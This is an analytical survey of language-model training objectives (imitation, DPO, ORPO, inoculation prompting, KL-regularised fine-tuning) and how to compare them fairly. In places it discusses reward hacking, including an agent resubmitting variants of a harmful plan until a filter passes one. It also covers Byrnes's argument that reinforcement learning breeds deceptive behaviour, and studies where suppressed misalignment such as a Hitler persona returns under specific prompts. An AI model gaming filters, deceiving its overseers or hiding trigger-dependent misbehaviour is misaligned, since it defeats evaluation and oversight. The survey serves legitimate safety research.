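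Imitation is the safer way to get actions, and Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem doesn't cover it, but it limits the system to roughly what the engineer would think of. Filtering is even safer if few plans reach the filter. Suppose the filter mistakenly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that submits 1,000 variants of a harmful plan then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the mistakes are independent. Training the agent to pass the filter would add reward hacking.

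The researcher Wei Dai objected to Shah that goal-directed systems are economically efficient, and that competition may push the alternatives to become more like them. Shah answered that the risk of catastrophe counts against goal-directed systems, so the alternatives don't have to be as efficient. Dai's concern also applies to Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that extending the system to agents is a current research direction, and that the safety argument alone doesn't cover those agents.

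### What imitation contributes

Dropping reinforcement learning would matter for another reason if Byrnes is right about where assistants get their good behaviour. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, so a model trained on a kind reply in some context becomes more likely to write one there. People don't work like this. Someone who watches another person queue for ice cream learns what queuing achieves, but has no reason to join unless they already want ice cream or want to fit in.

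On this view, current models do impressive things mainly because people would do them in similar circumstances. Byrnes roughly guesses that a model's chance of writing a correct proof of some hard theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Measured in bits, pretraining accounts for about 95% of that improvement.

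The safety argument divides a model's behaviour into three types: behaviour that is kind and stays kind, behaviour that is kind only until the model can gain from betrayal, and everything else, such as incoherent or bad-tempered replies. Human text contains far more of the first type than the second. Training on human approval removes much of the third type but doesn't change the ratio of the first to the second, because judges can't tell them apart. Training on task success reinforces whatever works, including deception, so Byrnes expects it to increase the second type relative to the first.

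The best reply to Byrnes is that reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, so what it selects depends on the tasks and rewards. Byrnes accepts much of this, including that early training environments had bugs that rewarded cheating and that fixing them should reduce the damage. Byrnes doubts only that the damage can reach zero. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed models less than fine-tuning on the same task, which also supports the reply, although they measured abilities and not motives. But Højmark and colleagues found that a training run without safety training made a model increasingly responsive to what its grader would reward. The evidence fits a narrower version of Byrnes's claim, that heavier reinforcement learning erodes good behaviour when bad behaviour can earn reward.

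Bengio and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from imitation. They warn in their 2025 proposal that imitating people also means copying their deception and self-preservation, which would be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities even if its morals were no worse than an ordinary person's. Human text contains both kindness and deceit, so both points can be true, and the disagreement is partly about how much of each survives later training.

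Scientist AI would avoid the risk but also lose the benefit. It would learn that people keep promises without becoming inclined to keep them, much as Byrnes's observer learns about queues. LawZero accepts this and writes that its training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. A planner built on such a predictor would have no human habits to fall back on where its instructions were incomplete, so its designers would have to specify every limit that an imitator might have learned from text.

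## Comparing objectives fairly

Most of the evidence for a new training objective comes from the people who proposed it. They choose the baselines and usually tune their own method more carefully. A fair comparison changes only the objective and keeps the data, starting model, computation and tuning effort the same. This is difficult because different objectives need different data and settings.

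### Equal tuning effort

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* compares eight methods that learn from chosen and rejected responses without a reward model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of the strength β with four learning rates for each method, then compared each method's best results.

One of the eight is odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning and needs no reference model:

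loss = −log π(chosen) − λ · log σ( log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected) ), where odds(y) = π(y) / (1 − π(y))

Here π(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. According to *ORPO* (2024), using odds suppresses rejected responses less severely than using plain probabilities. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.6 and training brings the difference inside σ to 2. The rejected response's probability then falls to 0.17 if the objective uses odds, but to 0.08 if it uses probabilities.

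In its original one-stage form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B. DPO won 23.4%, but it started from a fine-tuned model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and then trained it on ORPO's preference term alone, ORPO won 24.1%, so the original gap came from the training pipeline rather than the preference term.

After tuning, all eight methods won between 87% and 93% of comparisons on a summarisation task. On the harder instructions in the ArenaHard benchmark, however, the four methods that train on the gap between chosen and rejected responses scored 19.0% to 21.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model, while the four that raise or lower each response's probability separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Using odds instead of ratios to a reference model made no consistent difference.

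The starting checkpoint also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that the last stretch of pretraining changes what later preference training does, so two models with the same architecture and similar scores are not interchangeable as starting points. Training on the same number of tokens doesn't guarantee equal computation. DPO, for example, runs both responses through the reference model as well as the model being trained.

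### Six objectives on the same tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives for teaching a model a specialised task with harmless data.

| Objective | What the model learns from | Added safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct answers | None |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | Unsafe responses among the rejected ones |
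| Conditional fine-tuning | Answers that follow a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" | The markers |
| Inoculation prompting | Answers to prompts, half of which also request a fault such as reward hacking | The requests |
| Odds-ratio preference optimisation | Preferred answers, plus a contrast with rejected ones | Unsafe responses among the rejected ones |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Correct answers, with a penalty for leaving the reference model | None |

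The study used five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of all the weights. Training runs used 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity. The study measured harmful compliance as the attack success rate of harmful requests placed in five jailbreak templates.

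When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with a 9.3% attack success rate. ORPO's accuracy was 13.5 points lower, at 60.0%, while its attack success rate was only 0.6 points lower, at 8.7%. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective matters little at small training budgets, but that at large ones plain fine-tuning and DPO make models much more vulnerable, while ORPO and KL regularisation limit the increase.

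Their own averages over all budgets don't fit this conclusion well. The table shows the same model's attack success rate in per cent, with 95% intervals.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
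| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On mathematics, KL regularisation has the highest attack success, and its interval does not overlap with that of plain fine-tuning. Only ORPO has lower attack success than plain fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting, which Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend as a practical default, has higher. On the other three tasks, all the intervals overlap. Averaging is unlikely to have hidden an objective that starts badly and ends well, because Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that the objectives were about equal at small budgets.

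The design has other weaknesses:

- DPO and ORPO trained on examples of unsafe responses, which plain fine-tuning never saw. ORPO's advantage may come from this extra information. Fine-tuning on safe replies to the same requests would be a fairer baseline.
- All six objectives used one learning rate. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate for fine-tuning was 12 times the best one for the preference stage that followed.
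- The weight on the KL term was 0.001. If it applies per token, a divergence of one nat per token changes the loss by only 0.001. Such a small term should leave training almost unchanged, so it is hard to see how it could both raise attack success and, as they report, prevent persona drift.
- They mention no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the intervals may leave out the variation between training runs.

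Three of the printed formulas are also wrong. The one for DPO omits the reference model, and the one for ORPO uses probabilities where it should use odds. The KL formula subtracts the divergence from a loss that training minimises, which rewards moving away from the reference model. These may be misprints, but the appendix does not show which formulas the code used. It lists only settings, and gives no value of β for DPO. Anyone repeating the experiment would do better to take the losses from the original papers.

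The study is a good template for what to measure, but it doesn't establish a ranking of the six objectives, because other data can reverse the order. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), ORPO produced the least safe models when the training data was harmful. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues studied several replacements for the usual fine-tuning loss and also did not propose a single best one.

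### Whole curves instead of single points

The two results at 800,000 tokens can't show which method is better, because inoculation prompting is more accurate and ORPO is slightly safer. It would be more useful to know how vulnerable the inoculated model was when its accuracy was 60%. To find out, developers can save checkpoints throughout training, repeat the run with different strengths, and plot harmful compliance against accuracy for every checkpoint. One method is clearly better only if it produces less harmful compliance at every level of accuracy that matters.

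Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several pretraining objectives in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tuning the learning rate and batch size for each. Conditional training, from which conditional fine-tuning comes, performed best overall. It uses a classifier to score each sentence of the training text, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence based on its score, and prompts the trained model with a "good" marker. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. However, the same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned what that classifier fails to detect.

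For penalised reward, it is possible to calculate the best achievable curve before training anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known optimum, for which

log( π_opt / π_ref ) = r/β − log Z

Averaging this equation over the optimum's responses gives KL( π_opt ‖ π_ref ) on the left. Averaging it over the reference model's responses gives −KL( π_ref ‖ π_opt ). Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z and leaves

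E_opt[ r ] − E_ref[ r ] = β · [ KL( π_opt ‖ π_ref ) + KL( π_ref ‖ π_opt ) ]

In the earlier example, training raised the share of responses that cite a source from 20% to 50% at β = 0.721. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.223 and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.193. Their sum multiplied by 0.721 is 0.30, which equals the gain. No other policy with the same KL(π ‖ π_ref) can have a higher average reward.

Developers can estimate the limit from the reference model alone:

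1. Sample about 1,000 responses to each prompt and score them.
2. Choose a value of β and weight each response by exp( r/β ).
3. Subtract the plain average reward from the weighted average. The result is the largest possible gain.
4. Divide the weighted average by β and subtract the logarithm of the average weight. The result is the KL divergence at which that gain occurs.
5. Repeat with other values of β to trace the curve.

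Small values of β need more samples, because a few high-scoring responses then carry most of the weight.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with this limit. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. The table shows the largest reward gain in each method's sweep of settings, within the range of KL divergence studied.

| Method | Safety, Zephyr-7B | Summarisation, Pythia-1B |
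|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.218 |

Best-of-n sampling comes very close to the limit, but at the far end it needs almost 10,000 responses per prompt. The trained methods fall well short of the limit. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The test may be somewhat unfair to DPO, which doesn't use the reward model's scores.

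The sweeps also show how misleading an untuned baseline can be. Across 18 settings on the safety task, DPO's largest gain ranged from 0.51 to 1.69. That range is much wider than the difference between the best DPO and GRPO runs.

A model close to the limit has a high score but may not give good answers. If developers also have a more trusted reward, the same samples can help predict the gap between score and quality. Developers weight the responses by the proxy reward and average the trusted reward. The printed definition of the estimator swaps the two rewards, but the proof uses them correctly. In the earlier example with an overrated third response, this calculation gives both the rise and the fall in true acceptability without any training.

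### Skill, harm, drift and diversity

A single combined score can hide an important change. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured persona drift with questions about narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic traits, and found that at large budgets inoculation prompting left models with as much drift as plain fine-tuning. Scores on standard tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias hardly changed, so those tests alone would not have revealed the drift.

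General ability doesn't predict safety either. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that training on harmless translated data made models up to four times as likely to comply with adversarial requests, and that this change was unrelated to general ability. The change depended heavily on the training and test languages.

A comparison should also check that a model can't score well on a measure trivially. A model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, so the test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Drift is lowest when the model learns nothing, so a comparison should report it together with the gain in skill. It is useful to measure KL divergence on the new task as well as testing old abilities, because KL divergence partly predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*.

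Diversity is easy to overlook, and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure it. One measure is the number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Another is whether a model can still adopt different viewpoints when the prompt calls for them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tests this and varies the pressure of DPO over a fortyfold range, which is good practice. But it applies DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1, so comparing the two directly would mix the effect of the objective with that of the model. Plain fine-tuning runs on both models provide a common baseline.

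### Tests on signals the objective never saw

Inoculation prompting shows why the test has to differ from the training signal. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues designed the method for flawed data in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). When the only available coding examples contain code that cheats by hard-coding the answer to a visible test, developers add an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They leave the instruction out when people use the model, and hope the model has learned to cheat only when asked.

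This worked in four settings, including cheating on coding tasks and agreeing with users' wrong answers, with little loss of the skills the data was meant to teach. Instructions that more strongly produced the bad behaviour before training tended to work better. But wording can matter a lot. In the experiment on agreeing with users, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

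Vennemeyer and colleagues used the method on correct training answers rather than flawed ones. Half of their prompts asked for a fault that the answer did not contain, which probably taught the model to ignore such requests. That could help against jailbreaks, but the mechanism is different, and the result is weak evidence about inoculation on flawed data.

Even where inoculation appears to work, it may only hide the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, seven of ten models gave that name at most 1% of the time. When they used the same instruction in the test, the rate was close to 100%. Telling the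 models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases.

The same problem can occur without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. With the inoculation instruction from training restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. On-policy training reduced this to 12%, but it did not help every model.

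A good test set should include prompts that resemble the training data in format, wording and topic, and others that contradict the training instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests every training variant both with and without the original instruction. Developers could look for other risky prompts by comparing the model's internal states on each prompt with its states in the training context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that these states are more similar for prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour.

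When an objective uses a learned score, a fair comparison needs a different judge, preferably human, that played no part in training or in choosing between checkpoints.

### The largest models tested

| Comparison | Largest model |
|---|---|
| Pretraining objectives that use preference scores (Korbak and colleagues) | 124 million parameters |
| Reward gained for a given KL divergence (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | 7 billion |
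| Forgetting after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (Chen and colleagues) | 8 billion |
| Six fine-tuning objectives on harmless data (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | 9 billion |
| Preference losses without a reward model (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 14 billion on mathematics, 8 billion on general instructions |
| Hidden misbehaviour after inoculation and similar remedies (Dubiński and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion; GPT-4.1's size is not public |

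Model size can change how objectives compare. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments on general instructions, the eight methods were hard to tell apart at 3 billion parameters, but the two groups separated at 8 billion. They suggest that differences show up mainly when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. A developer with a new objective should therefore test it on at least two model sizes, with several seeds at each. If the ranking changes between sizes, the developer has little basis for predicting how the objective would perform on a leading assistant.
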